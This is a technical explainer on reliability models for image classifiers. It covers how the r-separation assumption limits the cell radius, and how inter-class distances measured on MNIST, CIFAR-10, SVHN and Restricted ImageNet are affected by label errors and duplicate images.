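# The r-separation assumption and the choice of cell radius in reliability models for classifiers

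## Estimating a failure rate by adding up small regions of the input space

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. A reliability model estimates how often a classifier will be wrong in use. One such model divides the space of possible inputs into small regions, estimates how often the classifier errs in each, and adds up the results, giving more weight to regions where more inputs fall. The calculation works only if each region has a single correct label. The r-separation assumption makes this plausible. It states that any two inputs of different classes lie at least some distance 2r apart, so a small enough region cannot contain both.

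### The quantity to estimate

Software engineers treat a program's reliability as dependent on how people use it as well as how it was written, since one user may keep hitting a fault that another never meets. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults in that study each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A hundred such faults together add 0.02 failures a year, while a single fault that causes a failure every five years adds 0.2. The number of faults is therefore a poor measure of reliability without an estimate of how often ordinary use triggers them.

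The description of ordinary use is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the program will meet. For a classifier of photographs, it gives the probability of each possible photograph being the next one to arrive. The probability of misclassification per input, or pmi, is then the chance that the next input drawn from the operational profile is one that the classifier gets wrong:

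$$\text{pmi} = \int_{\mathcal{X}} I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the input space, $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ is the probability density of input $x$ under the operational profile, and $I(x)$ is 1 if the classifier errs on $x$ and 0 otherwise. As the number of independent inputs grows, the share of errors approaches the pmi. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020), a precursor to the model, equates this weighted error rate with the probability of failure on demand. Safety engineers already use that measure under the standard IEC 61508 for systems that act only when called upon, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant.

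The obvious way to estimate a pmi is to draw inputs from the operational profile, label them, and count the errors. Ordinary accuracy testing does this, assuming that the test set resembles real use. But this method requires a lot of testing when errors are rare. A failure that affects one input in ten thousand may take many thousands of runs to show up even once, as Ray and Thakkar (2026) point out for software in general in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*.

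Their remedy is to split the input space and deal with each part separately. In one of their examples, a small safety monitor receives numbers from a distribution in which low values are by far the most common. Inputs below 50 make up 99.43% of use, and one call to an automated solver proves that the monitor behaves the same way on all of them. Only the remaining 0.57% needs sampling, and each run there is about 176 times as informative as a run on an input drawn from the whole distribution.

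### Robustness and astuteness

For classifiers, the evidence about a region usually comes from research on robustness. A robust classifier keeps its output when the input changes slightly, and neural networks are known for failing at this. An attacker can often change the output by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

Whether an input has changed "slightly" depends on how distance is measured. The usual choice here is the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest difference between two inputs in any one coordinate. For images, the coordinates are pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1. Brightening every pixel of an image by 0.1 gives a new image at distance 0.1 from the old one. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives an image at distance 1, although most people would say it had changed less. All inputs within a given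 distance of a centre point form a norm ball. In ℓ∞ distance, a norm ball is a cube (a square in two dimensions), which is convenient because equal cubes, unlike round balls, can fill a space without gaps or overlaps.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) defines a classifier as robust at a point, for a given radius, if it produces the same output throughout the norm ball of that radius around the point. A robust classifier can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input is robust everywhere but misclassifies every cat. A reliability estimate therefore needs a stronger property, which the paper calls astuteness, where the classifier outputs the true class throughout the ball.

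Their version fails if there is even one adversarial example anywhere in the ball. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) contrasts such worst-case definitions with probabilistic ones, which measure the proportion of the ball that is misclassified. The worst case matters to someone who expects an attacker, but the proportion is the useful number for a failure rate, since a ball in which one input in a million is misclassified should add almost nothing to the total. In the probabilistic version, the astuteness of a region is the probability that the classifier outputs the true class for an input drawn from that region.

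### The four steps

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) built a reliability model on this quantity in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. Many of the same researchers extended it to larger image problems and to robots in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021). Both papers explain the model with a toy problem set by Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1, and they belong to two classes, which one can picture as red and green traffic lights. The model has four steps.

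1. Partition the input space into cells, small cubes that together cover it. In the toy problem the authors lay down a grid of 250 × 250 squares with sides of 0.004. (They call this length the cell's radius. In ℓ∞ distance the radius of a square is half its side, here 0.002.)
2. Estimate the operational probability of each cell, $\mathrm{Op}_i$, which is the chance that the next input falls in cell $i$. This takes a record of inputs from real use, or something that resembles it. The record needs no labels. A training set may be a poor substitute, because developers often collect similar numbers of examples from every class however rare some classes are in practice.
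3. Estimate the failure probability of each cell, $\lambda_i$, which is the chance that the classifier errs on an input that falls in cell $i$. The assessor draws random points from the cell, runs the classifier on them, and takes the share of wrong outputs. This is one minus the cell's astuteness. The authors draw the points evenly across the cell, on the view that inputs so close together differ only by noise.
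4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the products over all $m$ cells:

$$\text{pmi} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier of cats and dogs has an input space of only three cells.

| Cell | Operational probability | Failure probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.0030 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.0150 |
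| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.0188 |

The classifier will misclassify just under 2% of its inputs. Cell C receives 5% of the inputs but accounts for four fifths of the errors. A plain average of the three cells' failure probabilities would give 10.7%, which is far too pessimistic for these users. It might be about right for other users. If 50% of their inputs fell in A, 15% in B and 35% in C, the same classifier would have a pmi of 10.85%.

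Images have so many pixels that evaluating every cell of the input space is infeasible. Dong and colleagues instead apply the same principle to a random selection of data points, evaluating a norm ball around each and taking the weighted average of the results.

The sum is correct for any division of the input space, however large the cells, provided that the two probabilities for each cell are correct. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the same kind of sum to teams of language-model agents and uses broad categories of task, chosen so that the tasks within a category are about equally hard. The classifier model needs much smaller cells because of step 3.

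### Labels for points that nobody has labelled

To count the wrong outputs in a cell, the assessor has to know the right output for every point sampled from it. Sampling 1,000 points from each of the 62,500 squares in the toy problem would require 62.5 million correct labels. People have labelled only the points in the dataset, and the sampled points are new inputs, which for an image classifier would be pictures no one has seen.

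Ordinary software often escapes this difficulty. Ray and Thakkar assume a condition that a machine can evaluate on the program's output, so every run can be checked automatically. No such condition exists for "this is a picture of a cat"; if one did, it could replace the classifier. Software testers call the lack of a reliable source of right answers the oracle problem. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) describes two ways of coping. Automatic checkers, often machine-learning models themselves, can flag suspected errors, but they raise some false alarms. Human labelling is more accurate, and choosing the samples well reduces its cost but doesn't eliminate it.

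A wrong label can greatly distort the estimate. In cell C of the example, suppose the classifier outputs "dog" for 70% of the points and "cat" for 30%. The cell's failure probability is 0.30 if it contains dogs, as in the table, but 0.70 if it contains cats, which raises the pmi from 1.88% to 3.88%. In cell A, where the classifier almost always outputs one class, a wrong label would raise the pmi from under 2% to more than 80%.

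Zhao and colleagues use the single-label assumption that all inputs in a cell share one correct label if the cell's radius is below r, where r is half the smallest distance between two inputs of different classes. One human label then applies to every point in its cell. They describe this as enlarging the test set, with each labelled data point acting as a "seed" whose label is given to the new test points around it. This greatly reduces the labelling needed, but its justification depends entirely on distance. In a single-author paper five years later, Zhao warned that a small distance between two inputs does not by itself establish that they pose the same task.

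Even if the r-separation assumption holds, someone still has to determine each cell's label. The model divides cells into three kinds and has a labelling rule for each.

A normal cell contains at least one labelled data point, and all the data points in it have the same label, which becomes the cell's label. The model is designed for this case, and the cell's label is as reliable as the human labels and the single-label assumption.

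When a cell is empty, meaning it contains no labelled data points, the assessor runs the classifier on random points from the cell and takes the most frequent output as the cell's label. The estimated failure probability is the share of those points on which the classifier's output differs from that label. If cell C were empty and its true label were "cat", the most frequent output would be "dog", and the estimate would be 0.30 instead of the true 0.70. With two classes, the estimate can never exceed one half, however bad the classifier is in that cell.

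To rule such cases out, Dong and colleagues assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. That is enough with two classes but not with ten, because a classifier could be right on 20% of the points in a cell, twice the rate of random guessing, and still give one particular wrong answer on 50% of them. Dong and colleagues say the assumption is strong if the classifier fails badly in some regions, and suggest finding those regions and paying people to label them. The vote is the weakest part of the model, because the classifier is judged against its own answers where there is no other evidence.

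The remaining kind is the cross-boundary cell, which contains inputs of more than one true class. Under the single-label assumption it should not exist, but r is only an estimate and some data are noisy, so data points with different labels do sometimes appear in the same cell. The method then assigns the cell no label and conservatively sets its failure probability to 1, as if the classifier got everything in it wrong. In the example, this would raise the contribution of cell C from 0.015 to 0.05 and the pmi to 5.38%. The rule applies only when conflicting labels have been observed. If all the data points in a cross-boundary cell come from one side of the boundary, the method treats it as a normal cell, and if the cell has no data points, as an empty one.

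How often each rule applies depends on cell size. With larger cells, each human label covers more inputs and fewer cells are empty, but more of them straddle a boundary, and some will do so unnoticed. Smaller cells make the single-label assumption safer, but they spread the same data points over more cells, so correctness is judged by the classifier's own outputs in more of them. The model's only firm requirement is that the radius be below r. Nobody knows r for a real classification problem, so Zhao and colleagues have to estimate it from the labelled data they already hold.

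## What r-separation says and how large a cell it permits

Yang and colleagues introduced the r-separation assumption in research on adversarial examples, to settle whether making a classifier robust must also make it less accurate. Reliability researchers then borrowed it to decide how large a cell can be while still having a single correct label.

### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

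In 2020 there was good reason to suspect that accuracy and robustness conflict. Yang and colleagues ran some of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network with ordinary training classified 93.81% of the test images correctly, but none when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 (about 8 of the 255 brightness steps). The most robust of the training methods they first compared gave 48.58% accuracy under this attack, but only 84.46% on unaltered images.

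Some researchers had concluded that the conflict between accuracy and robustness was unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues supported this view with an artificial problem in which every highly accurate classifier does badly under attack. Each input is a list of numbers. The class can nearly always be read from the first, and the others follow bell curves centred on r for one class and on −r for the other. An attacker who can move every number by 2r can therefore make one class look like the other.

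Yang and colleagues objected that the classes in this problem overlap. The centres of the curves are 2r apart, but a bell curve never reaches zero, so any input could have come from either class. They argued that real image classes have a gap between them that is much larger than the attacks in typical experiments.

Their definition makes the idea of a gap precise. Let $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ be the set of all inputs of class $i$ that the data distribution can produce. Together, these sets make up the support of the distribution. The distribution is r-separated if

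$$\mathrm{dist}(\mathcal{X}^{(i)}, \mathcal{X}^{(j)}) \ge 2r \quad \text{for all } i \ne j,$$

where the distance between two sets is the smallest distance between a point in one and a point in the other. A distribution that satisfies this for one value of r also satisfies it for every smaller value. From here on, r means the largest such value, so that 2r is exactly the smallest distance between two classes.

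Suppose an input is a single number between 0 and 1, the colour reading of a sensor pointed at a traffic light. Red lights give readings from 0 to 0.40, green lights give readings from 0.50 to 1, and no light gives a reading in between. The closest red and green readings are 0.40 and 0.50, so the separation distance is 0.10 and r is 0.05.

### A classifier built from distances

Yang and colleagues proved that every r-separated distribution has a classifier that is both accurate and robust. It is right on every support point, and its output stays the same when the input moves by less than r. The proof constructs the classifier. For an input $x$, find the distance to the nearest support point of each class, and divide by r to get a score:

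$$f_i(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}^{(i)})}{r}$$

The classifier outputs the class with the smallest score.

A support point of class $y$ has a score of 0 for $y$, because it belongs to that class. Every other class is at least 2r away, so every other score is at least 2. Moving the input changes its distance to any class by no more than the distance moved, so a move of at most r changes each score by at most 1. The score for $y$ is then at most 1 and the others are at least 1, so the score for $y$ is still the lowest, or tied for lowest.

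In the traffic-light example, a reading of 0.38 scores 0 for red and 0.12/0.05 = 2.4 for green. If noise moves the reading to 0.42, the scores become 0.4 and 1.6, and the output is still red. The classifier switches to green at 0.45, where both scores equal 1.

The limit is "less than r" because the readings 0.40 and 0.50 can both reach 0.45 by moving exactly 0.05, and no classifier can output both colours there. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, add that no continuous function can give every training point its own label throughout a ball of radius exactly r.

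The theorem proves that a good classifier exists but doesn't show how to train one. The construction requires the distance to each class's full support, and a developer has only a finite set of examples. Replacing the support with those examples gives the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest example. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) proves that on r-separated distributions this classifier approaches the best possible robustness as the number of examples grows. The paper also gives a counterexample from a related family of classifiers, which use the labels of all the examples, weighted according to distance. The classifier in the counterexample becomes accurate with more data but never becomes robust.

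Yang and colleagues trained neural networks of standard design with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, they reached 100.00% accuracy on unaltered images and 99.99% under attack. This shows that such a network can represent a robust and accurate classifier for those images, but not that training could find one without seeing them.

Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, point out that the theorem places no bound on the size of the classifier. Kim and colleagues studied how many parameters a network needs to fit a set of examples along with a ball around each. When the balls are tiny compared with r, the network needs essentially no more parameters than it would to fit the examples alone, but the requirement grows with the radius. In ℓ∞ distance, once the radius exceeds half of r, the first layer may need as many units as the input has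 coordinates (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image), provided there are more examples than coordinates.

Too little data can also limit robustness. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, considered problems in which a straight boundary separates the classes with just enough room for robustness to radius r. With $n$ examples of $d$ coordinates each, the ordinary error can shrink in proportion to $1/n$, but for some of these problems the robust error of any training method is at least proportional to $d/n$. A trained classifier may therefore fail in balls with a radius just below r even though a perfect classifier exists. If the classes have extra room beyond r, the dependence on $d$ disappears.

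### Three limits on size

The reliability model needs only the theorem's premise that classes lie at least 2r apart. This premise leads to three size limits, depending on the shape of the region and what it has to exclude. For each limit, the diagram shows one region of traffic-light readings that satisfies it and one that breaks it. R marks possible red readings, G marks possible green ones, and dots mark the gap.

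```
                        0.20      0.30      0.40      0.50      0.60      0.70
                        |         |         |         |         |         |
possible readings       RRRRRRRRRRRRRRRRRRRRR.........GGGGGGGGGGGGGGGGGGGGG

cell, side 0.08                         [=======]
cell, side 0.12                            [===========]

one ball, radius 0.09              (========o========)
one ball, radius 0.11            (==========o==========)

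two balls, radius 0.04                  (===o===) (===o===)
two balls, radius 0.06                (=====o=====)

(=====o=====)
```

Two inputs in the same grid cell differ by at most the cell's side in every coordinate, so their ℓ∞ distance is at most the side. If the side is below 2r, they cannot be support points of different classes. The radius is half the side, so the condition is a radius below r. In the example, the side must be below 0.10. The cell from 0.36 to 0.44 meets this condition and contains only red readings, while the cell from 0.39 to 0.51 is too wide and contains both colours. A cell above the limit doesn't always contain both, because that depends on where the grid falls. On a grid with sides of 0.12 that starts at 0, the cells nearest the gap run from 0.36 to 0.48 and from 0.48 to 0.60, and neither contains both colours.

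**A ball around one labelled support point.** Every support point of another class is at least 2r from the centre, so a ball with a radius below 2r excludes them all. This limit is twice the radius allowed for a cell, because the labelled point is at the centre of the ball but could be at the edge of a cell, a full side length from the opposite edge. A ball of radius 0.09 around the reading 0.40 ends at 0.49, just short of the first green reading at 0.50, while a ball of radius 0.11 reaches 0.51 and includes that reading. The limit allows for a centre as close to another class as r-separation permits, and most points have more room. For example, a reading of 0.20 is 0.30 away from the nearest green one.

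**Balls around differently labelled points.** An assessor may want to give each labelled point's label to its entire ball, including the parts that lie in the gap. Balls with different labels must then not overlap, or some points would receive two labels. If two balls of radius ε share a point, their centres are at most 2ε apart. Points with different labels are at least 2r apart, so their balls cannot overlap when ε is below r. For example, balls of radius 0.04 around 0.40 and 0.50 do not overlap, but balls of radius 0.06 share the stretch from 0.44 to 0.46, which would be labelled both red and green. Neither of the larger balls contains a possible reading of the wrong colour, so excluding other classes from each ball is not enough to prevent conflicting labels.

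Grid cells cannot produce this kind of contradiction because they don't overlap. Dong and colleagues use "cell" and "norm ball" interchangeably and require a radius below r for both. This rule is safe because it satisfies all three limits.

The limits also assume that the separation and the cell use the same kind of distance. If someone measures the separation in straight-line distance but uses cubes as cells, the side must be below $2r/\sqrt{d}$, because opposite corners of a cube with $d$ dimensions are $\sqrt{d}$ times its side apart. For a CIFAR-10 image, this makes the permitted side about 55 times smaller. Egosi and colleagues include the same correction in their results.

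### Points outside the support

The definition of r-separation covers only support points, while the reliability model also assigns labels to other points. Zhao and colleagues phrase the single-label assumption in terms of the "datapoints" in a cell, which might mean only inputs that could really occur. But the method draws points uniformly at random from the whole cell and judges each by the cell's label. For an image, each such point is a picture with a separate random change to every pixel. A camera would never produce most of these pictures, so r-separation does not define labels for them.

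The cell from 0.36 to 0.44, for example, is within the size limit, and every reading that can occur in it is red, but its upper half lies in the gap. Suppose engineers, if asked about the readings in the gap, would call everything from 0.43 upwards green. A classifier that matched their labels everywhere would output green on one eighth of the cell. The method would record a failure probability of 12.5%, although the classifier makes no errors on readings that a light can produce.

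The estimate can also be too low. Suppose a classifier outputs green from 0.39 to 0.40 and red in the rest of the cell. If real readings spread evenly from 0.36 to 0.40, the classifier is wrong on a quarter of them, but the method again gives one eighth. The labels in the gap affect the estimate only because the assessor samples there. They don't affect the pmi itself, because the operational profile gives those readings zero probability.

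The separation distance can exceed about 0.004 only if some pixel arrays belong to no class. A photograph of a cat can be turned into a photograph of a dog by changing one pixel value at a time by one brightness step. If every array along the way had a true class, that class would have to change between two neighbouring images, which are only 1/255, or about 0.004, apart.

Zhao and colleagues partly acknowledge this by saying they believe r-separation holds for inputs with "physical meanings". That restriction makes the belief much more plausible, but the belief then no longer covers most of the points their method samples. Dong and colleagues remark that, once cells are small enough, only a small share of them correspond to physically plausible images.

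### Consistent labels and correct labels

An assessor can still label the gap by convention, giving every point in a ball the label of the labelled point at its centre. If the balls have a radius below r, no point gets two different labels. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, describe the reliability model as assigning a "conflict free" class to each cell, but a class can be free of conflict and still be wrong.

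Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, separate the two with a pair of definitions. Let $h$ be the classifier, $c$ the function that gives the true class, and $B_\rho(x)$ the ball of radius $\rho$ around an input $x$. The "constant in the ball" risk uses the true class of the centre for the whole ball:

$$R^C_\rho = \Pr_x\big[\text{some } z \in B_\rho(x) \text{ has } h(z) \ne c(x)\big]$$

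The "exact in the ball" risk uses the true class of each point:

$$R^E_\rho = \Pr_x\big[\text{some } z \in B_\rho(x) \text{ has } h(z) \ne c(z)\big]$$

In the earlier example, the engineers call everything from 0.43 upwards green. With balls of radius 0.04, a classifier that switches from red to green at 0.45 has a constant-in-the-ball risk of zero, because every ball around a red reading ends by 0.44 and every ball around a green one starts at 0.46 or later. Its exact-in-the-ball risk is above zero, because it disagrees with the engineers between 0.43 and 0.44, which lies inside the ball around 0.40. A classifier that switches at 0.43, as the engineers do, is right everywhere and has an exact-in-the-ball risk of zero, but its constant-in-the-ball risk is positive and therefore worse than the first classifier's.

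Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the exact version for their theory, but it requires the true class of every point in the ball, which an assessor does not know. The constant version requires only the label of the centre, but *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that this convenience relies on a strong assumption about the data, such as a margin between the classes. Yang and colleagues' astuteness uses the constant version, so their theorem guarantees agreement with the label of the centre, not with the label a person would give each altered image. How often these labels differ depends on the images and the radius. Siedel and colleagues observe that a label becomes less certain with distance from the labelled point, and that evenly distributed test noise does not reflect this.

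Some measures use neither kind of true label. In his 2025 review, Zhao defines probabilistic robustness as agreement with the classifier's own output at the centre. He lists the 2021 reliability model among the methods for estimating an average of this quantity, although the 2021 paper uses true labels.

### Two factors of two

Anyone applying these limits to a published separation has to check whether it is the full distance between classes or half of it. Kim and colleagues define their separation constant as half the smallest distance between classes and require the ball radius to be below that constant. Egosi and colleagues use the full distance and, for straight-line distance, require the radius to be below half of it. The two conditions are equivalent, but applying one paper's rule to the other's number gives a limit that is wrong by a factor of two.

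Yang and colleagues reported from their measurements that the separation, meaning the full distance 2r, is 3 to 7 times the radius of typical attacks. In the reliability papers, Zhao and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both mistakenly give this ratio for r itself. On the original figures, r still exceeds the attack radius, but only by a factor of about 1.5 to 3.5.

For the two-dimensional toy problem, Zhao and colleagues estimated r as 0.004013, which is half the minimum distance between points with different labels. They write only that they calculated the minimum distance, without mentioning that they halved it. But Siedel and colleagues, who received their two-dimensional datasets from Zhao's group, report a smallest distance of 0.008026 for one of them, exactly twice the estimated r.

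The second factor of two is in the cell size. Zhao and colleagues chose a "cell radius" of 0.004 for the toy problem so that it would be just below the estimated r of 0.004013, but 0.004 is the length of the cell's side. The grid limit would have allowed sides of up to 0.008026, so the cells are about half as wide as they could have been. This is safe for the labels, but it means more cells to evaluate.

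Mistaking the full separation distance for r is the dangerous error. In the traffic-light example, someone who took r to be 0.10 might choose a cell radius of 0.09. The cell's side would then be 0.18, and a cell from 0.36 to 0.54 would contain both colours. If the same person also used 0.09 as the side instead of the radius, the two errors would cancel and each cell would contain only one colour. The simplest protection is to check that the cell's full side is smaller than the smallest distance between differently labelled inputs.

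## The distances measured on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other datasets

Researchers estimate the unknown r by finding the closest pair of examples with different labels in a dataset. Yang and colleagues did this for four image datasets, and the reliability papers base their argument for r-separation on the results.

### Finding the closest pair

MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs. SVHN contains about 99,000 photographs of digits on house numbers. Restricted ImageNet contains about 268,000 photographs from the larger ImageNet collection, grouped into nine classes.

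For every training image, Yang and colleagues computed the ℓ∞ distance to the closest training image with a different label. The smallest of these distances is the train-train separation. They repeated this for every test image, again measuring to the closest training image with a different label, to get the test-train separation. They used an exact search. Faster approximate methods can miss the closest image and so overstate the distance, which could lead someone to choose cells that are too large. On CIFAR-10, an exact search must compare about 1.1 billion pairs of training images from different classes.

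The table gives the measured distances and the radius of the attacks used in the experiments. The last three columns are calculated from the train-train distance, which is the smaller of the two distances in every row.

| Dataset | Attack radius | Train-train distance (2r) | Test-train distance | Estimated r | 2r ÷ attack radius | r ÷ attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
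| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 | 36 | 18 |

Two other groups have repeated parts of this work. Siedel and colleagues pooled the training and test images of CIFAR-10 and found a smallest distance of 0.211765, so no two test images of different classes are closer than the closest training pair. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, obtained the same values as Yang and colleagues for MNIST and, apart from rounding, for CIFAR-10. For Restricted ImageNet they report 0.235 and 0.271, whereas Yang and colleagues report 0.180 and 0.224. The two groups might have shrunk the photographs differently, which would change the pixel values.

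Park and colleagues added two datasets. STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, has a train-train distance of 0.369 and a test-train distance of 0.345. CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, has a train-train distance of 0.067 and a test-train distance of 0.114, though there is reason to doubt these two figures.

The smallest distance between two classes depends on the pair. For CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues report 0.211 for the closest two classes and 0.412 for the two furthest apart, with an average of 0.309. A single r for the whole dataset is therefore stricter than most pairs require.

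### Three to seven times the attack radius

Yang and colleagues report that the separation 2r is 3 to 7 times the attack radius. This holds for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but for Restricted ImageNet the ratio is 36. The ratio is that high because the attack radius is unusually small, not because the images are unusually far apart. With the attack radius used for CIFAR-10, it would be 5.8.

Zhao et al. and Dong et al. mistakenly apply the ratio to r itself. On SVHN this would be dangerous, because it would make r at least 3 × 0.031 = 0.093, almost the full distance between the closest differently labelled images.

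On SVHN, r is only one and a half times the attack radius, although Yang and colleagues describe the attack radius as much smaller than r. This ratio is enough for their theorem but leaves little room for error in the measurement.

### What a distance of 0.212 means

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, one for each of three colours at each of 32 × 32 pixels. Any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212, or 54 of the 255 brightness steps, in at least one of these values. The other 3,071 values could be identical, or they could all differ by nearly as much.

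This is easy to satisfy, because two unrelated photographs nearly always differ by more than 54 steps somewhere, for example where one shows bright sky and the other a dark tree. Siedel and colleagues also expect high values for images, since the ℓ∞ distance is the largest of thousands of differences. MNIST is an extreme case. Most of its pixels are close to pure black or pure white, so the distance between two digits is close to 1 if even one pixel lies inside the stroke of one digit and outside the stroke of the other. The average distance from an MNIST training image to the closest image of a different digit is 0.990.

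The ℓ∞ distance can also be large between images that look the same. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel produces large differences in pixel values at sharp edges between light and dark, so the original and the shifted copy can be further apart than a photograph of a cat and one of a dog.

### Wrong labels and duplicate images

Yang and colleagues left out three of the 73,257 SVHN training images to get the figure of 0.094. Two are copies of the same picture, one labelled "1" and the other "5". The third is a very noisy image that they considered clearly mislabelled. From Restricted ImageNet they left out three pairs of duplicates, each with one copy labelled "cat" and the other "dog", and two noisy images.

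Without these exclusions, the measured separation of both datasets would be zero. Because r is estimated from the closest pair of images with different labels, two identical images with different labels make the estimate 0, however far apart all the other images are. No cell is then small enough to satisfy the model's condition. By contrast, one wrong label in 73,257 changes measured accuracy by only about 0.001 percentage points.

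Leaving out the duplicates is easy to defend. If every picture has one true class, one of the two labels must be wrong, so the pair is not evidence that the classes touch. Leaving out the noisy images is harder to justify, because house numbers in real use may sometimes be so blurred that a 1 looks like a 5. Such images would then belong to the operational profile, and an r measured without them would apply only to legible images.

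Benchmark builders make similar exclusions before anyone measures distances. The builders of CIFAR-10, for instance, left out line drawings and pictures of several objects of the same kind. Yang and colleagues say that there may well be dogs that look like cats, but that such images mostly don't occur in the standard datasets because these are "quite clean". They also warn that working with curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security.

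#### How common label errors are

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known test sets for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels fitted poorly with a trained model's predictions. Five paid workers then looked at each flagged image, and the researchers counted the label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

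| Test set | Images | Wrong labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 50,000 | 2,916 | 5.83% |

The true numbers are probably higher, because the workers saw only the images that the algorithm had flagged. Some of these images also have no clear label. The five workers reached no majority on 32 of the 54 images from CIFAR-10. For such an image, the single-label assumption is doubtful even if the cell contains no other image.

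The label errors in MNIST and CIFAR-10 don't show up in the minimum distances. The test-train distance is 0.812 for MNIST despite 15 wrong test labels, and 0.220 for CIFAR-10 despite 54. A wrong label lowers the minimum only if the image lies very close to another image of its true class, and few images have such a neighbour. In SVHN, a mislabelled image did have a near-duplicate, and the minimum collapsed.

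A wrong label can also make the separation look too large. If a picture of a cat lies very close to a picture of a dog but is labelled "dog", the pair has matching labels and drops out of the calculation.

#### How common duplicates are

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for duplicates of the CIFAR test images by using a trained network to find the most similar image for each one and then judging the pairs by eye. In CIFAR-10, 286 test images had a duplicate in the training set and 39 had one within the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. In CIFAR-100 the share was 10%. Most duplicates came from the same camera shot but were processed differently, for example with a colour change or a small shift. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) applies a stricter standard and puts the number of near-duplicates in the CIFAR-10 test set at about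 800, or 8%.

Barz and Denzler found no exact duplicates in CIFAR-10, which helps to explain why its minimum distance stayed above 0 without excluding any images. They did find some in CIFAR-100, which casts doubt on the distances that Park and colleagues report for that dataset. Park and colleagues give a minimum ℓ∞ distance of 0.067 but a minimum straight-line distance of 0. Two images at a straight-line distance of 0 are identical, so their ℓ∞ distance must also be 0, and the two results cannot both be right for the same data. If some of the exact duplicates have different labels, the correct ℓ∞ minimum is 0. It would be unwise to base a cell size on the reported 0.067.

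Both CIFAR datasets come from a pool of about 80 million images gathered automatically from the web, which contains many more duplicates than the datasets do. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) describes removing about 24,000 duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images and about 60,000 of CIFAR-100 test images from this pool. A larger dataset drawn from the same pool would be more likely to contain mislabeled duplicates, unless its makers removed the duplicates first.

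### Distances within a class

A large distance between classes is more informative if images of the same class are close together. A cell could then hold many images, and finding the same label on all of them would be evidence for the single-label assumption. If images of the same class are as far apart as images of different classes, a typical cell holds at most one image, so it cannot show a conflict even if uncollected images in the cell have a different label.

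Park and colleagues report a within-class distance of 1.0 for every image dataset they measured. This is the distance between the two images of a class that are furthest apart, so each class contains two images that differ as much as possible in some pixel value. It doesn't show how far a typical image is from its nearest neighbour in the same class.

Their other experiment is more useful. They gave each test image the label of the closest training image in ℓ∞ distance and counted how often this was right. (Their main table prints the error rates under the heading "accuracy"; the appendix has the correct figures.) The method was right for 78.92% of MNIST images, 18.23% of CIFAR-10 images and 11.34% of STL-10 images. Random guessing would be right for about 10% on each dataset. CIFAR-10 is still separated by 0.212 because the closest training image, though usually of the wrong class, is far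 away.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. They replaced the labels in each dataset with random ones and measured the separation again. With ten random labels, an image's nearest neighbour has a different label nine times out of ten, so the distance to the closest image with a different label is roughly the distance to the closest image overall. The table compares the train-train distances for the true and random labels.

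| Dataset | Minimum, true labels | Minimum, random labels | Mean, true labels | Mean, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.485 |

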